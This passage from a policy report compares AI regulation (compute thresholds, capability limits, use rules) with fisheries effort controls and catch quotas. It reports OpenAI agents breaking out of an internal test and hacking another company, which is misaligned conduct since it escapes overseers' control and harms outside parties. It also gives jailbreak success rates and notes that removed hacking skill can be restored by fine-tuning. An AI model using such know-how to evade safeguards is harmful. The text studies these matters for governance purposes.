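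Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, in which a model tries to exploit real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The cuts removed 9.5 of the 57.2 percentage points that the new model would otherwise have gained over Kimi K3, or about a sixth, so the version released to the public was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

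Moonshot does not seem to have set a pass mark, but its stated aim suggests a relative limit, which is to stay below the best model that anyone can already download. By Moonshot's own figures, the released version stayed below the rival open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%. Such a limit rises whenever any developer publishes a stronger model. A fishery would have a similar quota if it let each boat land as much as the best boat had landed the year before.

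The experiment also supports Hooker's point about compute. The two versions of K3.1 Pro were trained on different data but probably used about the same amount of compute, so a compute threshold would have treated them alike. A rule based on capability can reward a developer for leaving material out of the training data.

The reduction may not last. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, and fine-tuning is cheap enough that someone with a collection of hacking material could try to put back what Moonshot left out. Removing a capability is therefore least secure when a company publishes its model's weights. It is also most useful then, because the company has few other ways to prevent misuse after release, unlike a company that keeps its weights private.

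### The argument for use rules

Supporters of use rules think regulation should focus on how people use a model rather than on the model itself. In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (2025), Frazier and Reddie compare careful, experienced drivers taking large pickup trucks down a narrow street at 10 miles an hour with inexperienced teenagers driving small Fiats at 90. The Fiats are much more likely to kill someone, even though the trucks are more powerful. Both groups must obey the same speed limit because the danger depends mainly on how people drive.

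By the same reasoning, a small model in a sensitive setting may do more harm than a large one in a research lab. Frazier and Reddie give the example of a model trained mostly on English-language medical literature from North American hospitals. If a rural clinic in sub-Saharan Africa uses it to analyse patient records, it may perform badly because the patients, the diseases and the way staff write their notes may differ from those in its training data. The clinic could not predict this from the model's training compute or from a test for dangerous abilities, because the harm comes from the model performing worse than the clinic believes it does.

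Frazier and Reddie propose that developers disclose what their training data covers, where it came from and how old it is. An industry body or a government institute could then rate each model for particular uses, much as a ratings board labels video games, and a rating could expire as the data aged. This is a mild rule on use because it informs users such as clinics without forbidding anything.

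The EU AI Act goes further. Its list of high-risk uses covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, including credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Within each area, the Act lists specific tasks, such as filtering job applications, marking exams or judging whether someone can repay a loan. An AI system intended for one of these tasks counts as high-risk, however much it cost to train, unless its provider can show that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural job. The requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, good training data, records of what the system did and human oversight. The Act's compute threshold applies to a separate category, systemic risk.

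The duties can also fall on a company that changes how a model is used. A company that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants takes on the duties of a high-risk provider, even though it trained nothing. A rule based on training compute would not cover that company.

The case for limiting capabilities or uses is strongest for ordinary harms. Frazier and Reddie list bias, unreliable answers, disinformation and misuse as problems that arise in models far below the frontier, and Heim and Koessler agree that compute is the wrong trigger for rules on hiring discrimination. But Frazier and Reddie concede that compute may be a rough guide to capability in what they treat as edge cases, such as autonomous scientific discovery and synthetic biology. California's law on catastrophic risk deals almost entirely with such cases, so much of this disagreement is about which harms a frontier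 AI law is meant to address.

### Where capability limits and use rules part

A company might train a model that can break into hospital networks and keep it on a locked server. Frazier and Reddie's argument implies that this model is less of a concern than a small one already making decisions about patients. Under OpenAI's framework, it is a concern as soon as it reaches the Critical threshold, because it could cause harm before any customer uses it. A thief could copy the weights. An employee could misuse the model, and Anthropic recommends controls on everyone up to the chief executive for that reason. The model could also act on its own, as OpenAI's agents did in the summer of 2026 when they broke out of an internal test and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

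Misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend, may be more dangerous when the developer uses the model than when customers do. Anthropic judges in its *Risk Report* (2026) that most forms of misalignment are more likely to cause catastrophic harm through the company's own use of its models than through customers' use.

Supporters of use rules can fairly reply that testing a model is also a way of using it, so the law could cover testing too. But such a rule would be close to a capability rule. It would have to apply before anything went wrong, and it couldn't sensibly cover every internal experiment. Officials would need to know which models were capable enough to make an experiment risky, and that would require the capability tests that a use rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

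A use rule needs a list of uses, but a general-purpose model has too many to list. The EU's list works for employers and banks, which know what they bought the software for. It doesn't cover helping someone make a nerve agent, and that person wouldn't register the use anyway. The European Commission can add uses within the list's eight areas, but adding an area would take new legislation. A capability limit avoids this problem, because a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems is dangerous whether the target is a hospital or a power station.

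But a list of dangerous abilities can have gaps too. Anthropic names energy, robotics and weapons development as fields where automated research could threaten international security, but for now it tests only for automated AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. The abilities on the list also have legitimate uses. Defenders of a network need to find its flaws as much as attackers do, and a regulator can't learn from testing a model which of them will use it. With Astra, OpenAI gave trusted defenders more access than the public and warned that its safeguards would sometimes block legitimate security work. OpenAI found the danger by testing a capability, but it then had to decide who could use that capability and for what, as a use rule would.

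Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. If so, a model's raw ability overstates the danger when the safeguards are good, and a rule on users understates it when they are bad. While the weights stay on a company's own servers, the company can refuse a request, watch an account or withdraw the model. After it publishes the weights it can do none of these things, so capability before release is the last thing anyone can regulate with confidence.

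### What each would have to show

Capability limits work only if someone can measure the capability in time, which has become harder as models improve faster. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Kimi's rise from 33.3% to 81% also took about three months. A regulator that updated its tests once a year, as often as California reviews its definitions, would have missed both jumps.

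The time available to assess a model depends on who controls it. OpenAI took 25 days to go from suspecting that Astra was Critical to deciding that it was, which was possible because it could hold the model back. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, had less time to examine Kimi K3 for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), because Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights within eleven days of its release.

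Ideally, a test would give warning before a model reached the threshold. An early version of Anthropic's policy asked for a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in scale away from danger. The company admitted in 2024 that its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence. By February 2026, it had difficulty judging even an existing model. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

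Rules that limit uses depend on catching misuse when it happens. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. That is a large improvement, but about one request in twelve still got through. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The real odds should be lower, because attempts resemble one another and OpenAI also runs filters outside the model and watches for suspicious accounts.

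A hospital or an employer is easier to supervise than a hacker because it has an address and keeps records, and an inspector can ask how it chose its software. For the catastrophic harms covered by the American laws, enforcers have to catch people who hide. If such a person runs a downloaded model on private machines, no company sees the requests, and the police may learn of the misuse only from its victims.

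## What effort limits and catch quotas achieved in fisheries

*Can catch share fisheries better track management targets?* (Melnychuk, Essington and colleagues, 2012) is the largest direct comparison of effort controls and catch quotas, covering 345 stocks of 158 species in eleven regions from 2000 to 2004. It found that fleets took far more than intended from 41% of the stocks under effort controls, 13% of those under fleet-wide quotas and 9% of those under catch shares. This is evidence for limiting catch rather than effort, but the three groups of fisheries also differed in where they were and who ran them.

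### How closely fleets kept to their targets

Melnychuk and colleagues calculated three ratios for each stock. The first is the catch divided by the quota. The second is the exploitation rate (the fraction of the stock that the fleet takes in a year) divided by the rate managers aim for. The third is the stock's biomass, or total weight, divided by its target biomass. A ratio of 1 means the fishery is on target.

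The two ratios can differ. In the earlier example, the quota was 20,000 tonnes, meant to be a fifth of the stock, but there were only 60,000 tonnes in the sea. If the fleet catches exactly its quota, it has obeyed the limit and the first ratio is 1. But it has taken a third of the stock instead of a fifth, so the second ratio is about 1.7 and the stock is heavily overfished.

For each ratio, Melnychuk and colleagues measured the five-year average and how far the ratio deviated from its target, and checked whether the average passed a minor or a major danger line. The percentages above refer to the major line for exploitation, 1.5 times the target rate. The counts below follow from those percentages and the size of each group.

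| Type of control | Stocks with exploitation data | Stocks above 1.5 times the target rate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch shares for more than 75% of the catch | 55 | 5 | 9% |
| Catch shares for 25–75% of the catch | 24 | 4 | 17% |
| Fleet-wide quota, with few or no catch shares | 67 | 9 | 13% |
| Effort control | 27 | 11 | 41% |

The numbers are so small that two more over-exploited stocks under catch shares would have eliminated the advantage of catch shares over fleet-wide quotas. The gap between effort controls and the rest is less likely to be due to chance, but 27 stocks are too few to estimate the over-exploited share under effort controls precisely. If these stocks were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between a quarter and three-fifths.

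The difference also appears only in the worst cases, with very bad outcomes more common in effort-controlled fisheries. After Melnychuk and colleagues accounted for region and other factors, the type of control had no significant effect on the average exploitation rate or on how often fleets exceeded the target by at least 10%.

Catch shares had their clearest effect on the first ratio, keeping catches closer to the quota from year to year than a fleet-wide quota alone did. A fisher with an individual share is personally responsible for exceeding it, and can often lease quota from another fisher to cover an unexpectedly large haul. But this advantage disappeared when Melnychuk and colleagues excluded stocks where the fleet had caught less than half the quota. Much of the extra variation under fleet-wide quotas therefore came from fleets catching far less than their quota, which does not harm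 the stock.

The type of control had no observed effect on biomass, partly because ocean conditions also affect fish numbers and a long-lived species may take many years to recover from earlier overfishing. A quota can also be set too high. European governments set allowable catches about 50% above what scientists recommended, on average, so a European fleet could keep to its quota and still deplete the stock. Several cod stocks off eastern Canada were under catch shares but still declined until officials had to close the fishery.

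The effects were therefore strongest on the quantity that managers controlled most directly, and there was no effect on the one they ultimately cared about. The same could happen with a capability limit for AI. Even if developers complied, whether harm fell would still depend on where officials had set the limit and on many factors the limit did not cover.

### Whether the type of limit made the difference

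Region affected the results more than any other variable. Of the 27 effort-controlled stocks, 21 came from the northeast and mid-Atlantic coast of the United States, where Melnychuk and colleagues describe over-exploitation as common. The other six came from elsewhere, so at least five of the eleven that were heavily over-exploited must have been in this region. Only six stocks in the region were under a fleet-wide quota alone, so there was little to compare the effort-controlled stocks there with.

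The fleet-wide quota group, by contrast, benefited from its mix of regions. Alaska and the US West Coast supplied 33 of its 67 stocks, and fleets there typically fished below the target rate. European fleets under the same kind of quota often fished above it. So comparing 41% with 13% largely means comparing one American coast with another.

Melnychuk and colleagues used several statistical models to try to separate the effect of the type of control from the effect of region. Adding the type of control to a model that already included region did little to improve how well it explained exploitation rates. In another model, which treated region as a background influence, major over-exploitation was still significantly more common among effort-controlled stocks than among stocks under catch shares, with fleet-wide quotas in between. This is the study's best evidence against effort controls,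 but it does not establish a clear difference between effort controls and fleet-wide quotas.

In a further test, the researchers estimated each stock's propensity score, the probability that it would be under catch shares given its region, habitat, catch size, maximum fish length, and the year the fishery developed. They paired stocks under catch shares with stocks without them whose scores were within 0.05. If two fisheries were about equally likely to have adopted catch shares and only one did, a difference in their results is more likely to come from the catch shares.

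Major over-exploitation was again less common under catch shares, even when the comparison excluded effort controls. But the scores measure how likely a stock was to have catch shares, so the test provides little evidence about how effort controls compare with quotas. Its reliability also depends on which factors were used to calculate the scores. An effort-controlled Australian prawn fishery received a high score largely because most other Australian stocks were under catch shares. The scores did not separately account for the quality of enforcement, or for any tendency of officials to choose fisheries where catch shares were likely to succeed.

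The effort group is mixed too, because it includes stocks that managers controlled with size limits. These limits restrict which fish a crew may keep, but not how long it may fish. Results for these stocks are therefore weak evidence about limits on days at sea, and even weaker evidence about compute caps.

A less obvious bias also favours quotas. Melnychuk and colleagues excluded 31 fisheries from the exploitation figures because officials had closed them at some point between 2000 and 2004. This is reasonable, since nobody can measure how well a closed fishery keeps to its fishing target. But it means that northern cod, which declined so far under quotas that Canada shut the fishery, is left out of the count of catch-share failures.

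Wealth also complicates the comparison. The study could include only stocks with reliable scientific assessments or catch records, so developing countries are poorly represented. Quotas depend on the same scientific work. Places that can run them well tend to survey their fish, inspect landings and punish cheating, so they might have managed effort limits well too. Melnychuk and colleagues suspect that the regional differences mostly reflect such features of government rather than differences in the sea.

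Later work supports this reading. In *Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives for Western North American Groundfish Fisheries*, Melnychuk, Banobi and Hilborn (2013) concluded that no single measure was responsible for success. A variety of methods could keep fishing near or below its target, provided that officials set quotas on scientific advice and enforced them. That condition is hard to meet, and because it assumes a scientific quota, the finding does not support relying on effort control alone. It does suggest that setting the right total quota matters more than dividing it into shares.

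The evidence therefore leans towards limiting the catch, but most of it comes from places that could already estimate how many fish they had. An AI regulator with unreliable capability tests would be in a weaker position than Alaska's fishery managers and should not expect the same results.

### Catch shares and collapse

*Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) used records of 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, of which 121 had adopted catch shares by the end. It counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was less than 10% of its highest catch up to that point. By 2003, about 27% of the world's fisheries had collapsed by this measure, and the rate among those with catch shares was about half that of the others.

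Catch shares were concentrated in a few places, such as Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia, so Costello and colleagues also used propensity scores to compare similar fisheries. After matching, fisheries with catch shares were about seven percentage points less likely to be collapsed, and each further year under catch shares lowered the risk by about half a point more. This yearly reduction was roughly enough to offset the rising risk in other fisheries. In a simulation in which every fishery switched to catch shares in 1970, only 9% had collapsed by 2003.

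The main objection is that these figures measure catches, and a small catch doesn't always mean that there are few fish. A fleet may land less because officials cut the quota to let a healthy stock grow, because demand has fallen, or because crews have moved on to another species. The measure also compares catches with the highest on record, so one unusually large catch can make decades of ordinary fishing look like a collapse.

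Costello and colleagues accepted that stock size would be a better measure, but no worldwide database of it existed. They argued that counting too many collapses would make the benefits of catch shares harder to detect, and they got similar or stronger results with other thresholds. This answers the objection only if the errors are equally common in fisheries with and without catch shares. Otherwise, they could create a difference or hide one. Melnychuk and colleagues used estimates of stock size for a much smaller number of fisheries and found no effect on biomass.

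The comparison also doesn't show that limiting the catch works better than limiting effort, because the fisheries without catch shares included some with fleet-wide quotas or effort controls and some with no effective limits. It may still be a good argument for catch shares over how the world's average fishery is managed.

### The race to fish

A fleet-wide quota and a catch share both limit output and can allow the same total catch, but they give fishers very different incentives.

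Suppose 100 boats share a quota of 10,000 tonnes and each catches 10 tonnes a day. The season lasts ten days, and every boat lands 100 tonnes. One owner then buys equipment that doubles the boat's daily catch. The season shrinks to 9.9 days, but that boat lands 198 tonnes while each of the others lands 99. The other owners have good reason to buy the same equipment. Once they all have it, the season lasts five days and every boat lands 100 tonnes again, but each owner has spent a lot on equipment.

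In this example, the quota holds the fleet's catch at 10,000 tonnes but does not stop boats from wasting money to catch it. If the regulator had given each boat a share of 100 tonnes, new equipment would not have entitled any boat to catch more.

In *Slowing the race to fish*, Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017) tested this theory on 39 American fisheries that had adopted catch shares. They matched each one with a similar fishery that had not, and compared both fisheries' season lengths before and after the change. On average, seasons became longer under catch shares, which is strong evidence that the race had slowed. This design isolates the effect of a rule better than comparing different regions at one time, because it also compares each fishery with its own past.

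Some fisheries were exceptions because earlier regulations had already given them long seasons, and in a few the season became shorter. In New England, the cod season lengthened while the haddock season shortened (Birkenbach 2018, *More Value From the Same Fish*). The exceptions tended to be cheaper species that crews caught alongside more valuable ones. When a crew spreads out its catch of the valuable species to get a better price, it may catch the cheaper one earlier. The study measured the timing of catches, so it doesn't show whether catch shares left more fish in the sea.

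Alaska's halibut fishery is the best-known example of the race. Officials set a total allowable catch, but almost anyone could join in, because the gear was cheap and the openings avoided the busy seasons for other fish. The number of boats rose to 4,206 in 1990. Hartley and Fina explain in *Changes in Fleet Capacity Following the Introduction of Individual Vessel Quotas* that the season grew shorter even when the quota was steady or rising, until many areas had only 24-hour openings. Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group that favours catch shares, puts the catch in those few days at about 43 million pounds in *United States Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fixed Gear Individual Fishing Quota Program*. An official of the halibut commission told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that "the real loser is the consuming public."

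Individual quotas began in 1995, and officials based each owner's share on past catches. If a crew exceeded its allowance by up to 10%, officials deducted the excess from the next year's allowance. If the excess was larger, the owner faced penalties, including confiscation.

The season went from a few days to 245. It has since grown longer, and in 2024 it ran from 15 March to 7 December, according to the federal agency NOAA Fisheries (2024). The number of boats landing halibut fell 62% between 1990 and 1999, to 1,613. Knapp reports in *Initial Effects of the Alaska Halibut IFQ Program* that the share of halibut sold fresh more than doubled, and that rescues and deaths in the fishery declined sharply.

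The race also killed fish that nobody landed. Crews set long lines of baited hooks on the seabed, and in the rush they lost or abandoned some of them, which went on catching halibut. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Twenty-Year Review of the Pacific Halibut and Sablefish Individual Fishing Quota Management Program* (2016) estimates that lost gear killed between 0.77 and 3.27 million pounds of halibut a year in the decade before the change, and between 0.038 and 0.28 million pounds a year afterward. The fleet landed between 35 and 61 million pounds a year from 1984 to 1990.

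Individual quotas gave crews a reason to throw back small fish. Large fish often fetch a higher price per pound, so a crew that may land only a fixed weight earns more by filling its quota with them. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council found that crews did discard more of the species under quota. But in the sablefish fishery, which switched to individual quotas at the same time, discards of other bottom-dwelling fish fell from an average of 5,477 tons a year in 1992–1994 to 2,608 tons in 1995–2015.

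The halibut fleet did not shrink as far as it could have. Its boats made 7,921 trips in 1999, or about five each. Hartley and Fina calculate that a boat fishing full time could make 25, so fewer than 320 boats would have been enough. But most owners also fished for salmon, crab or other species, and officials had limited how many shares one person could hold to preserve small boats and coastal communities.

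The halibut figures compare one fishery before and after a rule change, with no second fishery as a control. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council warns that many outside influences affected the fleet over the same period, and that no set of earlier years is a perfect baseline. These problems make it hard to attribute gradual changes in prices or fleet size to the rule, but they cast much less doubt on its effect on season length, which went from days to months as soon as the rule changed.

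An AI rule could set off a similar race if it gave the whole industry one undivided allowance. The AI Futures Project's ceiling on existential risk would do this if companies drew on a shared monthly total, because each would want to use it before the others did. A national total of research compute would have the same effect if it weren't divided into permits. A capability limit that applies to each model separately avoids the problem, since one developer's model doesn't use up another's allowance. A shared allowance can therefore cause a race whether the rule limits inputs or outputs.

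### Effort limits for tuna and cod

Melnychuk and colleagues left tuna out of their study because catch shares for tuna are rare, so the study omits one of the world's most valuable effort controls, the Vessel Day Scheme. Since 2007, the Parties to the Nauru Agreement, a group of Pacific island countries, have sold fishing days to the owners of purse seiners, large boats that encircle a school of tuna with a net. The countries agree on a yearly total of around 45,000 days and divide it among themselves. A boat longer than 80 metres uses one and a half days for each day it fishes, to roughly correct for its greater catching power.

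The scheme has been a financial success for the islands, whose income from tuna fishing rose from about $60 million in 2010 to around $500 million a year by the end of the decade. They have charged at least $8,000 per fishing day since 2015. Effort is also cheaper to monitor than catch, which matters especially here because foreign crews land fish in distant ports.

The scheme's effect on the fish is harder to judge. Scientists have found skipjack, the main species, to be in good condition, but skipjack breed quickly and might have withstood more fishing. The rise in income shows that the countries made access scarce and bargained together, but it does not show that a fixed number of days holds the catch steady.

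The European Union's attempt to save its cod went much worse. In 2003, it began to limit how many days boats in the North Sea and some neighbouring waters could spend at sea with gear likely to catch cod. From 2009, it gave each country an allowance in kilowatt-days, which are engine power multiplied by days at sea. The plan called for fishing mortality, the rate at which fishing kills the stock, to fall by 25% a year where cod were most depleted. Kraak and colleagues (2013), in *Lessons for fisheries management from the EU cod recovery plan*, found that the reductions had not happened.

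The days-at-sea limits were only partly to blame, because the plan also relied on catch quotas. Those quotas restricted landings, so a crew that had used up its cod quota could go on fishing for haddock or plaice and throw the cod overboard. Governments could also give back fishing effort to boats that used more selective nets or avoided areas with many cod. This persuaded some crews to change their gear, but it loosened the effort limit before anyone could be sure that enough cod had survived to justify it. The EU removed the effort limits from the plan at the end of 2016.

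## Whether regulated firms replace the limited input with others

Firms can undo the effect of a limit on days at sea or training compute by replacing the limited input with others. Whether they do depends on how well the other inputs can replace it and how much they cost.

### How much gear makes up for lost days

Suppose a boat's catch depends on its days at sea and the amount of gear it carries, while the fish stock stays constant:

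catch = days^a × gear^b

The exponents a and b measure how strongly the catch responds to days and gear, respectively. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, 10% more of an input adds about 5% to the catch. If a regulator cuts days by 20%, the owner has to multiply gear by 0.8^(−a/b) to catch as much as before. That means 25% more gear when a and b are equal, and 56% more when a is twice b.

Some inputs work only in fixed proportions. If each day of fishing uses one load of bait, a boat limited to 80 days catches 80 days' worth of fish, even if it has 100 loads. Cutting its days from 100 to 80 therefore lowers the catch by 20%, whatever else the owner buys.

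Between these extremes, substitution can work for small cuts and fail for large ones. Measure days and gear relative to their levels before the rule, and suppose that

catch = 2 / (1/days + 1/gear)

With 20% fewer fishing days, the owner needs 33% more gear to keep the old catch, but with half the days, no amount of gear is enough. A mild limit on an input may therefore achieve nothing while a severe one works, even though the technology is the same.

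Owners also replace a limited input only if doing so is profitable. Before the rule, the owner presumably carried the amount of gear that earned the most, so each extra net brings in less than earlier ones did. Rettig's FAO paper, *Practices and Problems with Licence Limitation in the USA and Canada*, describes constraints on substitution. There may be little worth buying for a certain type of boat, or new equipment may spread slowly enough for officials to adjust the rules in time. These constraints are weaker when the value of the fishery rises quickly and when extra fishing power is cheap. AI development in 2026 looks much more like a fishery where they are weak.

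### Salmon boats and prawn trawlers

British Columbia's salmon fishery is the classic case of substitution. In 1969, the Canadian government froze the number of licensed boats, and it later bought some of them out. Owners replaced old boats with larger ones, so officials required them to retire as much tonnage as they added. An owner who wanted a boat twice as big had to retire two. Some types of gear catch more fish per ton of boat than others, so officials also restricted switching between them. Rettig reports that the number of licensed boats fell by more than a fifth while the fleet's capacity grew substantially.

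Economists call this "capital stuffing" because owners put more capital into each unit of the input that the government limits. Squires and colleagues cite Pearse and Wilen's 1979 study of the salmon programme for the general point that limiting one dimension of effort leaves the others free to grow. Boyce (2004) also points to considerable evidence of such substitution, and notes that some fishing rules led to less seaworthy boats, which suggests that a substitute can be more dangerous than the input it replaces.

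The licences may have had some effect even though capacity grew. Salmon prices rose sharply in the same years, which would have drawn money into the fishery under any rules. Defenders of the programme argued that the fleet would otherwise have grown more, and they pointed to the halibut fishery, which had no licence limit until 1979 and also expanded. There was no similar salmon fishery without limits to compare with, so it is hard to tell how much of the new capacity made up for the limit on boats and how much was a response to higher prices.

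Alaska's officials had watched this happen and wrote tighter licences. Each one belonged to a person rather than a boat and covered one kind of gear in one area. By 1978, licences to fish with drifting nets in Bristol Bay were selling for $1,000 to $60,000. Buyers would pay that much only if they expected to earn more from fishing than they spent on it, so spending on equipment had not yet used up all the gains. Rettig treats the prices as evidence of some economic benefit, though other things affected them too.

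From 1984, officials in Australia's northern prawn fishery gave each boat one unit for every cubic metre of hull and one for every kilowatt of engine power. They then reduced the total through buyouts and compulsory cuts, and the fleet shrank from 216 boats to 132 by 1993. According to ABARE, the Australian government's bureau of agricultural and resource economics, hull and engine units fell through most of the 1990s while the average headrope, the rope along the top of a trawl net's mouth, got longer. A longer headrope generally means a wider net.

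In 2000, the regulator stopped limiting hulls and engines and limited headrope length instead. It cut the total length by 15%, then by another 25% in 2002 and 25% in 2005. ABARE expected owners to respond with bigger boats and engines, which would force the regulator to cut nets even further. Something similar had happened after 1987, when the regulator made boats tow two nets instead of four. Within four years, their fishing power had returned to its previous level.

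Kompas, Nhu Che and Grafton (2003), in *Technical efficiency effects of input controls*, used records of individual boats to estimate how the change from engines to nets had affected technical efficiency, which is a boat's catch as a percentage of the most it could have caught with the same inputs. ABARE gives the fleet's average as 75.1% in 1994 and 68.2% in 2000, so the same inputs yielded about 9% less than they would have at the 1994 level. Other things may have changed over those six years, so the differences between boats are stronger evidence than the trend. Efficiency was higher on boats with larger hulls and engines and lower on boats with longer headropes.

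ABARE also reports exponents for banana prawns that fit the formula above: 0.72 for days, 0.44 for headrope length and 0.38 for engine power. By these estimates, a boat that lost 20% of its days would need a headrope 44% longer to keep its catch, or 53% more engine power, or 22% more of both. The required increase in headrope length is probably more than 44%, because longer nets were associated with lower efficiency. Boats could therefore make up for lost days, but only with large increases in other inputs. The limits on time may also have had more effect than the limits on boats. The fleet fished 45% fewer days in 2002 than in 1998, although ABARE attributes part of that to lower prawn prices.

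Kompas and colleagues count the lost efficiency as a failure because the regulator wanted a profitable fleet. A government that wanted to slow AI development would welcome a similar loss if a limit pushed developers into a less productive mix of inputs, because they would reach a given capability later or at greater expense. Substitution would prevent this slowdown only if the substitute were nearly as good as the original input.

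Catch quotas have a similar weakness. Squires and colleagues note that a quota gives crews a reason to catch more of the species it doesn't cover. Likewise, a capability limit that covers only hacking and biological weapons could shift research towards other dangerous abilities.

### Substitutes for training compute

No government has yet capped training compute, so there are no data on AI developers comparable to the prawn data. The thresholds in force give developers little reason to replace compute with other inputs, because the reports and safety frameworks they require probably cost little compared with a training run of tens of millions of dollars. Developers have adopted several substitutes anyway, because they work.

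Games provided an early example. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined over 100 million positions a second, using rules that people had written. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the harder game of Go, used trained networks to pick out promising moves and examined far fewer positions. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, use this history to show how training and inference came to depend on each other. Training had replaced much of the search during play but not all of it, since a later version, AlphaGo Zero, was much weaker when it played without searching ahead.

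Developers of language models now make the opposite exchange and use more inference compute to get more out of the same training. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues derive a pattern that experiments had already found, in which each tenfold increase in inference compute adds about the same number of percentage points to accuracy. If each increase added 10 points, raising accuracy from 50% to 80% would take a thousand times as much compute per question.

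A developer uses compute for training once, but for inference each time someone asks a question. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, in the training data. Producing a token takes about two. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens will therefore use as much compute for inference as it did for training once it has produced about 30 trillion tokens, or 30 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. If the model writes 100 drafts of that length for each question and keeps the best, it reaches that total after 300 million questions.

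Heavy inference is therefore expensive for a company with a billion users but cheap for anyone who needs only a few very good answers, such as a laboratory designing its next model or an attacker looking for a single flaw. The uses that worry regulators most are among those where replacing training compute with inference costs least.

Extra attempts, however, help only if the model sometimes succeeds and someone can tell which attempt worked. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues explain that early language models wrote such poor answers that spending compute on improving the model made more sense than spending it on producing more answers. Like gear in the middle example above, inference can probably make up for a modest shortfall in training but not for a very large one.

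Ansari describes a hypothetical model that needs only a hundredth of the training compute because it uses more compute for each answer. The example illustrates why it matters that current laws don't count the compute used for inference.

Reinforcement learning makes inference more productive because it can train a model to check and correct its own reasoning without a separate program to judge the answers. A small amount of it improved OpenAI's o1 a great deal, yet California counts one operation of reinforcement learning the same as one operation of pre-training. Australia's prawn regulator similarly added cubic metres of hull to kilowatts of engine power, as though a unit of each contributed equally to the catch. Counting both inputs does not stop firms from replacing one with the other if a unit of one is much more productive.

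Developers can also replace some compute with better data, as Moonshot's two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest. But that experiment removed data and concerned only one skill, so it doesn't show how much a better dataset would add in general. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that the supply of high-quality text that a model hasn't been trained on is limited. A developer can generate more with another model, but that takes inference compute. Compute thresholds don't account for data quality.

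A developer can also build on an existing model. Fishing has no close equivalent, because a skipper cannot reuse the days another boat spent at sea. Once a company has published a model's weights, anyone can adapt them with little additional compute. Reuse probably spreads existing capabilities more than it creates new ones, so it weakens a limit meant to keep a capability rare more than one meant to hold back the frontier. A law can count the compute used for later fine-tuning together with that of the original training run, as California's does. Distillation, which trains a new model on another model's outputs, is harder to account for, because much of what the new model learns may come from compute that another developer used.

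Improvements after pre-training that are worth a tenfold increase in training compute, which is within the range that Heim and Koessler cite, would offset a 90% cut only if the developer would not have made them without the cap. Frontier companies already use reinforcement learning and long reasoning on their largest models. A cap gives them a reason to spend more on these methods, with money that would otherwise have gone to pre-training, but they may already have made the first and cheapest gains.

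### What a limit on all compute would leave open

Inference, reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data all need chips. If a government limited a company's total compute, the company could expand one of these only by cutting another. It could still use inputs that need few chips, such as data written by people, model weights published by others, and better algorithms.

Researchers also need compute to test new algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much. Barnett listed 36 pre-training improvements used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and worked out from the original papers how many operations the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was.

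Most of the improvements needed surprisingly little computation to test. The experiments behind the Transformer, the design these language models use, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips. California's threshold is 2.5 million times higher. A quarter of the improvements needed almost no operations to test because they carried out the same arithmetic more efficiently, though some of these needed many chips at once.

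Barnett then found that about half of the improvements would still have been possible under either a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, or a limit of eight H100 chips. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow the improvement of algorithms dramatically.

Losing half the improvements would still matter. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. If every improvement contributed equally, keeping half of them would reduce that factor to the square root of three, or about 1.7, and the compute needed would halve every fifteen months instead of every eight. The improvements certainly do not all contribute equally, and we can't tell from a simple count whether the half that took little compute to develop contributed more than the half that took a lot.

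The estimates could be wrong in either direction. Papers usually leave out failed experiments, and proving that a method works in a very large model can take much more compute than discovering it. But researchers under a cap would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner, and they might also turn to methods that suit small budgets.

New methods are also taking more compute to develop. Among improvements that took a significant number of operations, that number grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the median improvement in this group will take about 10^24 operations and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s in 2028. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress, but those levels are 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

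Under Larsen and Dean's 15% cap on capabilities research, a company that owned 100,000 H100s could still use 15,000 of them, which is fifteen times Barnett's projected median. Each experiment would fit under the cap, but the company could run fewer of them at once. The cap would slow discovery if discovery depends mostly on how many things researchers can try, but much less if it depends mostly on a few people having good ideas. We can't tell which from Barnett's figures, because they don't include the number of failed attempts before each success.

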